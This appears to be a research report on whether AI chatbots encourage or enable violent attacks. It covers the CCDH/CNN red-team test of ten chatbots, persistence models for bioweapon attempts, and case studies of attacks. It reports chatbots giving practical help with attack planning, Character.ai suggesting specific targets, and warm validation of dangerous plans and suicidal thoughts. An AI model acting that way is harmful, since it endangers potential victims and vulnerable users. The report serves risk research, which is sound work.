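Researchers can pose as users instead of relying on volunteers' logs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN published the best-known test of this kind in March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that they put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots in late 2025 and analysed 720 responses. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The supposed users were distressed and gradually moved towards violence, Android Authority reports.

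Most of the publicity concerned practical help, which eight of the ten chatbots gave in more than half of their responses. How often they tried to talk the user out of violence is more relevant to how many people would attempt an attack. On average they discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Anthropic's Claude did so in 76% of its responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

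Claude accounts for most of that average. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, Claude discouraged violence in about 55, and the other nine together did so in about 32 of 648, or 5%. Snapchat's My AI also refused to help in more than half of its responses but did not consistently discourage the user. Refusing to give information limits a user's capability but may not reduce their wish to attack.

Active encouragement was much rarer than help. Security Management reports seven cases, all from Character.ai, including suggestions to attack a politician and a health insurance executive. That would be about a tenth of Character.ai's responses and 1% of all responses in the test. The other chatbots mostly answered as if the user had asked about something ordinary. Someone who has hinted at a massacre might take a helpful, matter-of-fact answer as a sign that the plan is acceptable, but the test could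 not measure this because the users were not real.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. Google said the researchers had tested an older model, and that in an internal review its current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts. Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

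Some of this criticism is fair. Each chatbot gave only about four responses per scenario, and the researchers had written the scenarios to lead towards violence. The 12% therefore applies only to a particular set of difficult conversations in late 2025, not to everyone who mentions violence to a chatbot. The gap between Claude and the rest is harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested all ten chatbots on the same scenarios. It shows that developers could already build a system that usually objected.

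The CCDH's results also look much worse than those of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that mainstream systems challenged or redirected the user in more than half of their responses. The Institute's testers mostly expressed extremist opinions, while the CCDH's hinted at their purpose and then asked practical questions. Chatbots may be better at arguing with hateful opinions than at recognizing the purpose of a practical question, in which case they are least likely to object when the user is closest to acting.

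Newer systems have improved at least in how they respond to suicidal users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026) tested chatbots on simulated people in crisis, including a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked her directly about suicidal intent in their first response. Even so, the rate of seriously harmful behaviour was 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 gave crisis line numbers but also validated the suicidal thoughts.

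In several of the conversations the study describes, the harmful replies were warm, not hostile. A safety test that rewards kindness could therefore pass a chatbot that, like Chail's, affectionately agrees with a dangerous plan. The study did not cover violence towards others, and the earlier logs give little reason to assume that a system that handles suicide well will handle threats to other people as well.

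### Conversations that never reach researchers

Conversations usually become public because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, then excluded logs without signs of delusion. Conversations reach courts after someone has died or committed a crime. Someone who told a chatbot about a violent fantasy and received a sensible answer has no reason to share the log.

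An invented example shows how much this can distort a percentage. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone, and it encourages 20 of them. Half of those 20 later come to harm and give their logs to researchers, as do 1% of the other 980. The researchers receive about 20 logs and find encouragement in half of them, although the chatbot encouraged only 2% of the 1,000 people. A 33% rate in logs from people who came to harm could also be consistent with a very low rate among all users.

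Selection can also hide bad cases. People who still believe what a chatbot has told them would not report it as harmful, and someone planning an attack would be unlikely to volunteer for a study. The choice of quotations also affects the impression a single log gives. Hilliard's remarks omit the chatbot's praise for Chail's plan, and a reader who saw only that praise would not know that the chatbot had also told Chail to live.

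AI companies have the conversation data that researchers lack. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reports that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

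That estimate does not cover people who talk about killing others. The Irish Examiner reports that Meta said it contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. But Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its figure does not show how many of the threats arose in conversations with a chatbot.

Counting violent users would be harder than counting suicidal ones if they are much rarer, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the users flagged. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the AI model wrongly labelled 51 of about 181,000 user messages as violent, an error rate of roughly 0.03%. Those errors still made up 38% of the messages it flagged. The researchers did not search the remaining messages for violent thoughts the model had missed, so the true number could be higher than the 82 it correctly flagged.

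Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. Researchers could then make the missing comparison by taking a random sample of users who had described violent wishes, having people check the labels, and comparing what users wrote after the chatbot objected with what they wrote after it agreed. More determined users may also draw different replies, so the comparison would be most convincing if it covered the periods before and after a change of model, such as the withdrawal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o.

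## Persistence, and whether a chatbot could lengthen it

Someone who has started preparing an attack can still give up. Making an epidemic weapon would take months of difficult work, and Righetti expects people to lose motivation, run out of money or get caught along the way. Giving up is probably the most common outcome of the three, because guns and bombs are easier ways to kill. If conversations with a chatbot kept people from giving up, more attempts would succeed even if nobody learned anything from the chatbot.

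### How quickly people give up

Righetti calls the share of people still trying after a given time the perseverance rate. He starts from people who have already put in a month of effort, and his central estimate roughly halves each time the duration doubles:

Share still trying after *t* months ≈ 1/*t*

The table compares this estimate with three of his sources.

| Months | Righetti's estimate | His 90% range | 13 CBRN plots | 14 plots by lone attackers | Specialists surveyed (median) |
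|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 32% | 20–60% | over 46% | over 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 16% | 7–40% | over 38% | over 33% | 20% |
| 12 | 8% | 2–30% | over 23% | over 7% | 8% |
| 24 | 4% | 1–20% | over 8% | over 7% | – |

On this curve, half of those who reach one month stop before reaching two, but only about 8% of those who reach a year stop in the next month. This may be because half-hearted people leave first or because people find it harder to stop once they have invested a lot, and the curve fits either explanation.

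The figures for plots come from Rose Hadshar, who read public accounts of each case and judged how many months it had taken. Most of the lone attackers used explosives. Righetti treats the percentages as minimums because many of the plots in both groups ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. The specialists were asked in a survey how long lone attackers would work on a biological weapon, and superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Righetti reports lower medians from this survey in his main text than in his appendix: 35% at three months, 15% at six and 5% at twelve.

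Another source is a dataset that records how lone attackers in North America and Europe behaved, including whether they trained with firearms. Righetti guessed how many months of effort each behaviour represented. Roughly 80% of attackers did things that he thought might take one month, 40% did things that might take two, and 20% did things that might take four. Here too, the share of attackers halves each time the effort doubles, but this is weak support for that pattern because the months are guesses.

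As a check, he looked at how long people keep up diets, gym memberships, New Year's resolutions and online courses. In one dieting study, 71% of participants remained after three months and 44% after six. He treats these rates as upper limits because an attacker has a harder task than a dieter.

His estimate for three months is lower than any of the figures from plots or from the survey. One reason to go lower is that people who quit after a few weeks rarely come to anyone's attention, so recorded cases make attackers look more persistent than they are. Arrests make them look less persistent, and Righetti adds that people drawn to biological weapons may be unusually committed. The top of the 90% range at twelve months is 15 times the bottom.

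A month of effort can also be spread over many calendar months. Research that Righetti cites on avoiding arrest found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, and that 80% lasted more than a year, ten times the share on his curve. Many of them probably took a first step and then did little for long periods.

### What longer effort would do to the chance of success

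The survey also asked how likely a science graduate would be to succeed at the laboratory work after a given time. The median answers were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these answers with the perseverance curve gives the overall chance that a graduate who begins an attempt succeeds. The last two columns show the results if the share still trying fell only in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is time.

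| How long the person lasts | Chance of success | Share of people, 1/*t* | Adds to overall success | Share of people, 1/√*t* | Adds to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 0% (assumed) | 68% | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0.8% | 16% | 0.13% | 17% | 0.14% |
| 6 to 12 months | 3.5% | 8% | 0.28% | 12% | 0.42% |
| 12 months or more | 7% | 8% | 0.56% | 29% | 2.02% |
| Everyone | | 100% | 0.97% | 100% | 2.58% |

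Overall success rises from about 1% to about 2.6%, although nobody is more skilled at any given point. For better skills alone to produce the same result, the chance of success at every duration would have to be 2.7 times as high.

The square-root curve is also the slow end of Righetti's 90% range. At the fast end, overall success would be about 0.4%. Uncertainty about persistence therefore changes the estimate of overall success more than sixfold, even before accounting for any effect of AI.

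The example assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months and that effort beyond a year adds nothing. It leaves out the greater risk of arrest during a longer attempt. It also assumes that people who would otherwise have quit are as able as those who would have carried on. If people quit partly because they are bad at the work, keeping them at it would add fewer successes than the table shows.

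The survey's success rates may also be too high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks in a 2025 trial of laboratory work, about half the 12% predicted by specialists and superforecasters who had not seen the results. If all three of the survey's success rates are too high by the same factor, correcting them would lower both totals but leave the 2.7-fold difference unchanged.

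Technical help can partly substitute for persistence, because people who work faster may succeed before they lose interest. Righetti imagines ten people working on a weapon, eight of whom would quit after one month and two after three. If a month's work succeeds 10% of the time and three months' work 50% of the time, the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI let everyone fit three months of attempts into one, the expected number would rise to five.

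Persistence also affects how analysts should use results from laboratory trials. In his AI scenario, Righetti adds the ten-percentage-point gain from a three-month trial to the success rate of every graduate who attempts an attack. But on his curve, only 32% of them would last three months. If AI added ten points for those who lasted that long and nothing for the rest, overall success would rise from 1% to about 4%, rather than 11%. The true figure could be higher if AI let some people finish sooner or helped the most persistent more. If AI also slowed dropout to match the square-root curve, success would be about 8%.

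Forecasters seem to discount trial results too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI. They may have had other reasons for predicting a smaller increase, since such outbreaks include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts.

### The Pirkkala school stabbing

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy attacked three younger girls with a knife at their school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Security Management reports that he spent months using a chatbot to refine his manifesto and plan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* traces the first reports of this to a manifesto attributed to him, which named ChatGPT. Police later said he had used AI for hundreds of searches, according to *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*.

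The case shows that someone can prepare an attack over a long period while using a chatbot, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot helped him persist. A stabbing needs little preparation, so the months he took do not mean that he overcame the repeated failures that would discourage someone working on a harder weapon. Hundreds of searches over several months would also be only a few a day, and the word "searches" suggests that he wanted information more than company.

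He also had his own motive. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, concludes from the manifesto that he deliberately targeted girls out of misogyny. A psychiatric evaluation found that he did not understand his actions or their consequences. The court convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment, and the health authority ordered him into involuntary treatment. Evidence that the chatbot prolonged his effort would have to come from the conversations, for example, an exchange in which he wanted to stop and the chatbot's replies changed his mind.

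### Paid volunteers in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory recorded how long people kept working. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

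| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed for the required period | 64 of 77 (83%) | 64 of 76 (84%) |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

AI made no difference to dropout, and the difference in completion could easily be chance. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration. But people with AI started more of the tasks and usually got further through them. That could matter outside a trial, because someone who sees progress may be less likely to quit. However, over the eight weeks the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

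The trial cannot show how long an attacker would last, because Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. More than four in five stayed for eight weeks, whereas on Righetti's curve only half of the attackers who had worked for one month would continue for a second month. Pay probably kept many participants in the study whether or not they had AI, which could have hidden any effect of AI on motivation.

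The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls the result a snapshot of that period in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. They might, for example, underestimate them if many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well.

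### Giving up sooner, or later, with AI

Experiments on schoolwork suggest that AI can make people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants had an AI assistant for a series of problems and then lost it without warning. At the end, everyone had three problems to solve alone. Wrong answers weren't penalized, so skipping a problem meant giving up on it.

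In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for those who had never had it. Part of that gap may come from the analysis, which excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. That removed 41 people from the group without AI but six from the group with it, because AI could supply the answers. A second experiment avoided this problem and found a smaller gap, 10% compared with 7%, which could be due to chance. In the third, on reading comprehension, the rates were 8% with AI and 1% without.

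Persistence also seemed to depend on how people used AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do.

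Participants in these experiments gave up less often while they had the AI, and an attacker would usually still have the chatbot. The drop in persistence after losing the AI would matter more if a chatbot made the early stages easy and then refused to continue, or couldn't help with work done by hand. Its user might then quit sooner than someone who had struggled from the start. But an effect seen after ten minutes of solving fraction problems may not apply to someone who has been obsessed with an attack for months.

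Two longer studies had similar results. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, randomly assigned university instructors to offer an AI tutor or not, in courses with 2,379 students. Where sections of the same course could be compared, access to the tutor reduced participation in online coursework by 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, and lowered grades. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of people learning a game, in which on-demand AI help reduced the time they spent struggling with hard problems. They relied on the help despite knowing this was bad for them, and differences in performance remained weeks after the training ended.

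Health coaching, which is closer to the diets that Righetti used as a check, offers some evidence in the other direction. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* summarises a year-long diabetes prevention trial in which 64% of people completed a programme led by AI, compared with 50% for one led by human coaches. Part of the gap arose because more people started the AI programme. Among those who started, 68% finished the AI programme and 61% finished the human-led one, a difference that could be due to chance.

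The AI in that trial was also unlike a chatbot. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes it as an automated app that worked with a digital scale and sent personalised reminders. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* found that completion and retention rates for AI coaches ranged from about 10% to 93%. These studies suggest that a program designed to keep people at a task can sometimes match or beat a human coach. A general-purpose chatbot isn't designed to do this, but its reassurance might also keep a lonely user going after a setback.

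### Honest answers about difficulty

A chatbot could also shorten an attempt by telling the user how hard it would be. Someone who thinks an epidemic weapon is a few weeks' work might learn otherwise in an evening instead of after months of failure. A chatbot that flattered the user's abilities could prolong the attempt. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often either happens.

Researchers could test the idea with a long, difficult and harmless project, such as building a radio from parts. They could randomly assign volunteers to an encouraging chatbot, a frank one or none, and record when each person stopped. They would have to pay the same amount to those who quit and those who continued.

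If frank answers did discourage people, attempts could fall much more than successful attacks. The people easiest to put off are probably those who would soon have stopped anyway. In the worked example, those who stop within six months make up 84% of the people who try but only 13% of the successes, so discouraging all of them would leave 87% of the successes. The change would also appear in a different part of the model, because someone who quits within the first month does not count as having made an attempt.

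Some of those who stopped would still want to kill, like the CBRN plotters in Binder's data who turned to conventional weapons. A frank answer might only make such people switch to a gun or a bomb sooner.

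## What plots involving chatbots show

Some people planning attacks now ask chatbots for help, and researchers have begun to collect the cases. Most of the evidence police and prosecutors have released concerns practical help, which is relevant to estimating attackers' capability. It is harder to establish whether a chatbot also affected their wish to attack.

### Plots in Europe and North America

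*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. The analysis focuses on preparation for attacks and leaves out the much larger number of extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

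That choice suits a study of how attackers work, but it limits what the collection can show about how chatbots affect the number of people who want to attack. The collection would probably exclude someone who learned to hate from a chatbot and then picked up a kitchen knife without asking for advice, but it could include someone who had wanted to attack for years and asked one practical question. It also cannot show whether people who use AI are more likely to plot than people who don't, because every plot in it involved AI.

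In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the possible planning. ICCT attributes the suspected motive to an extremist ideology. The public allegation is about preparation, but police have released few details, so a chatbot could also have influenced the teenager's beliefs.

The publication Militant Wire keeps a similar database for 2025 and found a notable rise in such incidents that year, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). An excerpt in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes plotters using AI to learn, to picture the planned attack and to refine their tactics. These uses mostly make plotters more capable, although picturing an attack might also feed a fantasy about it. DW reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades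 fire in California had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities. Making the images could have strengthened a fascination with fire or only reflected one.

An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that chat logs in court filings increasingly contain requests for "ideological validation or attack justifications" as well as for instructions. A person who asks for a justification probably already has an attack in mind, so these requests fit encouragement better than induced demand. Emily Klein, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can shorten the path to violence by validating a person's grievances.

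If a shorter path leads people who would have attacked next year to attack this year instead, attempts rise for a while and then return to their old level. But a shorter path also leaves less time for people to lose interest or for a relative to notice, so some who would have dropped out may go through with it, which would raise the number of attempts permanently.

### The Florida State University shooting

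In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. A year later Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says records show that the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT to plan*). He allegedly asked about weapons and ammunition, and when he would find the most people on campus.

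If the account is accurate, the last question is evidence that he wanted many victims. Someone who asks when a place is busiest is already well on the way to a decision, so the question is not evidence that ChatGPT gave him that wish. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave factual answers of a kind available anywhere online. That reply is also about capability, so it would not address a complaint that the chatbot's calm, helpful manner had made the plan feel normal.

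The full conversations could show more about the chatbot's role. Months of exchanges about a grievance, with the chatbot agreeing and the user growing angrier, would suggest encouragement, whereas a few practical questions just before the shooting would suggest that the user treated it mainly as a search engine. Bond reports that after the shooting, OpenAI found an account linked to the suspect and passed the information to the police.

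### Former members of Boko Haram

Members of an armed group have already chosen violence, so the question is whether AI might change how much killing they attempt. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026.

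The former members described strong enthusiasm for AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes one former commander as saying, "God has helped us, and so will AI," and reports that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. The study, as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, reports that some said the group "had previously considered" such weapons. The group's use of AI remains conventional, but Juelich takes the enthusiasm for AI and the openness to these weapons together as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

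This could be latent demand. A group that considered a weapon but found it too difficult might return to it if it believed AI had made the work easier. But "considered" could mean anything from a conversation between commanders to a serious plan. The group may also have dropped the idea because guns and bombs served it well, as Jenkins would expect of an organisation that wants to rule territory.

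Interviews with 27 people who left and agreed to talk cannot show how common the interest was, and nothing suggests that AI created it. In *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Juelich herself says that people who focus on chemical and biological weapons overlook the everyday problems such groups mostly use AI for.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

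Hadshar's figures for Western countries in 2010–2019 come to about one attack per 3 million people a year. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and carry out attacks at that rate:

1,000,000,000 users ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 330 attacks a year

Even if chatbots had no effect on violence, their users would commit nearly one attack a day. Some of these attackers would have discussed their anger or plans with a chatbot, because people talk to chatbots about whatever is on their minds. Journalists could therefore still report an alarming new chat log every few weeks.

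The figure of 330 is a rough guide and depends heavily on the rate. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly report on terrorism, records 45 attacks in 2025. The EU has about 450 million people, so that is about one attack per 10 million people.

| Rate applied to a billion chatbot users | One per | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks worldwide, 2010–2019 | 700,000 people | 1,400 |
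| Attacks in Western countries, 2010–2019 | 3 million | 330 |
| Attacks in the EU in 2025, including foiled and failed ones | 10 million | 100 |
| Political killers in the United States, 1975–2025 | 70 million | 14 |

Chatbot users live all over the world, so neither the Western rate nor the global one fits them exactly. They are probably younger than the general population, as attackers are, which would raise the estimate. The first three rows count attacks rather than attackers. The last row is much smaller because most of those attacks killed nobody. The billion users include people who tried a chatbot only once.

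The published collections contain eleven plots in about 22 months, or six a year. If the Western rate of attacks in 2010–2019 still held and half of the people behind attacks used chatbots, about 140 attacks a year would involve a chatbot user. Six cases a year would become known if only one in 23 of those users sought a chatbot's help with the attack and left a record that became public. The count is far too small to show that chatbots have increased violence, and police publish too little about what is on suspects' phones for it to rule that out.

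As chatbot use grows, the number of attackers who use chatbots would also rise by coincidence. If the share of people who use chatbots rose from 10% to 60%, the number of attackers who used them would rise about sixfold with no change in the number of attacks. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may not lead to many more attacks, but that many more attacks will probably involve AI.

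Dass also points out that some lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted them on social media and tried to motivate them. Some now turn to ChatGPT instead. Where a chatbot has replaced a human recruiter, a case that seems to add to the number of would-be attackers may involve someone who would have plotted an attack anyway. The change could even reduce the number of attempts, if the chatbot does less to encourage an attack than the recruiter did.

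### What a causal claim needs

A claim that a chatbot led someone to attack requires at least that the conversations came before the plan. Jaswant Singh Chail had his plan and his crossbow before he opened the app, so the chatbot was not the source of the idea. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas alleges that the conversations came first. Timing is often the easiest part to check because chat logs are dated. But someone's first violent message to a chatbot may not be their first violent thought, so investigators would also need diaries, search histories and the memories of people who knew the attacker.

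Even the motive can be hard to identify. GNET concluded that misogyny drove the Pirkkala school attacker, but an EU document cited in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) gives no political motive and quotes his wish to do something "significant" and "exciting". A manifesto written with a chatbot's help is less reliable evidence of motive, because the chatbot may have supplied some of the reasons in it.

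Researchers need to compare attackers' chatbot use with that of their peers, because using a chatbot before an attack does not show that it contributed. Suppose 60% of men in their twenties in some country use chatbots every week. If 60% of the attackers in that group did too, there would be no sign of a link. If 90% did, attackers would be using chatbots more than their peers, and researchers could investigate why.

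Small numbers make that comparison weak. If chatbot use were unrelated to attacks, an average of 12 in every 20 attackers would still be weekly users, and chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in eight. The comparison group would also have to be as lonely as the attackers, since isolation could explain both heavy chatbot use and violence. The content of the conversations matters more than whether people had an account, so the best comparison would be between people whose chatbots agreed with their violent wishes and people whose chatbots objected.

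No single source has all the material needed to compare plotters' chatbot conversations with those of similar people. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies can see suspicious behaviour on their systems, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers collect interviews. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share this information. The centre would be meant to assess threats, but researchers could also use its records to make the comparison.

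The hardest requirement to meet is evidence of what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone encouraged by a chatbot might have found the same encouragement on a forum, as the Palm Springs bomber could have found his philosophy there. Earlier attempts, or a purchase made before the conversations began, would suggest that the attack was likely anyway. If someone abandoned a plan and resumed it after a chatbot praised it, that would suggest the chatbot made a difference. Most cases will allow only an estimate of the probability that it did, and people who already think chatbots are dangerous will give higher estimates.

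Comparing users before and after a company replaces an overly agreeable model would avoid guesses about individuals. This could work well for violent messages, which are fairly common, but badly for attacks. If 100 million people used the model, about 33 attacks a year would be expected among them at the Western rate. That number would typically vary by about six by chance, so a 10% increase caused by the model, or about three attacks a year, would be too small to detect.

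### When a rise in attacks would show

Researchers can look for an effect of chatbots by counting all attacks, without explaining any single one. If chatbots greatly increase the number of people who would attempt an attack, the total should rise. How soon anyone could notice the increase depends on how common the attacks are.

When events happen independently at a steady rate, chance typically moves the yearly count above or below its average by about the square root of that average. For an average of 300 attacks a year, close to the Western figure for 2010–2019, that is about 17 attacks. A doubling to 600 would be obvious. A 10% rise would bring the average to 330. Chance alone would produce a count that high about one year in 20 at the old rate, so one such year would be suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a rise.

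The table shows how long it would take to detect a rise at various rates. "Detect" here means having an 80% chance of seeing a count so high that the old rate would produce it less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that analysts know the old rate exactly and record every event.

| Events | Old rate | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Western countries | 300 a year | 11 days | 2 years |
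| Attacks in the EU | 45 a year | 10 weeks | 14 years |
| Political killers in the United States | 4 a year | 2 years | 160 years |
| Attempts to start an epidemic | 1 in 25 years | 230 years | 16,000 years |

Real counts vary much more than this. A European Commission series lists 120 terrorist incidents in 2023 and 58 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* (2026). That fall is more than four times what chance would typically produce, so either the underlying rate changed or the authorities changed what they reported.

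Analysts can learn even less from smaller changes. The security association ASIS International notes that EU attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while terrorism arrests rose from 449 to 486. An analyst could infer falling demand from the attacks or rising demand from the arrests, but chance could account for both changes. Lecerf and colleagues found that European security services considered the overall threat broadly stable compared with the previous year. The services' assessment is evidence against a sudden surge, but they could easily miss a 10% rise.

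Suppose wars, movements and policing typically changed the Western count by a quarter from year to year, on top of chance variation. Detecting a 10% rise would then take about 40 years instead of two. A doubling would still be detectable within a year or so, but analysts would have to rule out the other possible causes before attributing it to chatbots.

The rarest attacks are too rare for a count of attempts to show reliably whether the rate has risen. If attempts to start an epidemic averaged one every 25 years and that rate doubled, there would still be a 41% chance of no more than one attempt in the next 25 years, including a 14% chance of none. If the rate stayed the same, there would be a 26% chance of two or more. Even 25 years of observation could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. After a tenfold rise, the chance of seeing two or more attempts in the first five years would still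 be only about 60%, even if every attempt were detected.

### Commoner violence as an early sign

Analysts could instead track kinds of violence that are common enough to measure. If conversations with AI made people more willing to kill, lone attackers should commit more stabbings, shootings and vehicle attacks long before anyone could detect a change in attempts to start an epidemic. Because these attacks need little skill, their number depends more on motive than the number of sophisticated attacks does.

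Ordinary attacks and attempts to start an epidemic may not rise together. A chatbot that flattered young men who wanted fame might double the number of school attacks and have no effect on the few people who want an epidemic. Chatbots could also greatly influence those few people while barely changing the total number of attacks. Suppose the people most like potential epidemic attackers carry out 1% of ordinary attacks, or three of 300 a year. If chatbots made them ten times as likely to attack, the total would rise only to 327, a change that might take years to detect.

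The two counts could even move in opposite directions if attackers switched methods. If people who would have used a knife instead spent a year in a makeshift laboratory, recorded violence would fall while the danger of a catastrophe rose.

Common violence also has many other causes. Euronews (2026) reports research in which young people and minors accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, a threefold increase since 2021. The research attributes the increase to short online propaganda, recommendation algorithms and the vulnerability of adolescents. Because this period overlaps almost exactly with the spread of chatbots, the increase could be mistaken for an effect of AI, even though it began before most young people had used a chatbot.

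The attacks that come closest to indiscriminate killing are also poorly recorded. PERIL's count of nihilistic plots and attacks nearly doubled between 2025 and mid-November 2026. Chance would not normally produce so large an increase, but better recording may explain part of it. Cook reports that Europol keeps no statistics on this violence, partly because some of it falls under ordinary crime. Chatbots may also make plots easier to discover, since they leave written records that companies and police can find. Known plots could therefore increase even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

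An early indicator would be most useful if analysts broke it down by motive and by how each person came to attack. A rise concentrated among heavy chatbot users who wanted as many deaths as possible and had no earlier record of violent wishes would be much stronger evidence than a rise in the total. It would still depend on a few cases, and on police recording suspects' aims as carefully as their weapons.

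## Dissuasion and detection

Conversations with a chatbot that might encourage an attack could also prevent one. A chatbot that talked users out of their plans would lower the share of people who attempt an attack. It could also reveal a plan to a company that can warn the police, and such warnings would mostly stop people who have already begun.

### Whether dissuasion works

The evidence that chatbots give discouraging responses is much stronger than the evidence that these responses change what people do. The conversations about Charlie Kirk's assassination, for example, weakened conspiracy beliefs but not support for political violence. Nobody appears to have measured whether a chatbot's objection makes an attack less likely. The closest evidence is Jaswant Singh Chail's statement that he gave himself up because of what his chatbot had told him.

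Companies are nevertheless building such responses into their products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These concern child abuse rather than mass violence, but in both cases evidence of an effect would have to come from how many people called a helpline and what they did afterwards. Counting how many people saw the helpline number measures only what the company did.

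Even a very large company would struggle to measure a modest effect on attacks. Suppose a system flags a million users a year, of whom 330 would go on to attack. The company gives half of them a plain refusal and seriously tries to persuade the other half not to attack. If persuasion halved the risk, there would be about 165 attackers in the first group and 83 in the second, an unmistakable difference. If it cut the risk by a tenth, there would be about 165 and 149, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would be easier to measure whether users return to their plans in later conversations.

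Dissuasion has a clear advantage over detection because its mistakes do little harm. A novelist loses a moment reading a chatbot's unnecessary expression of concern, but a mistaken report to the police could bring armed officers to the door. A chatbot can therefore try to dissuade people on much weaker evidence than a company needs before it reports them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose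 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

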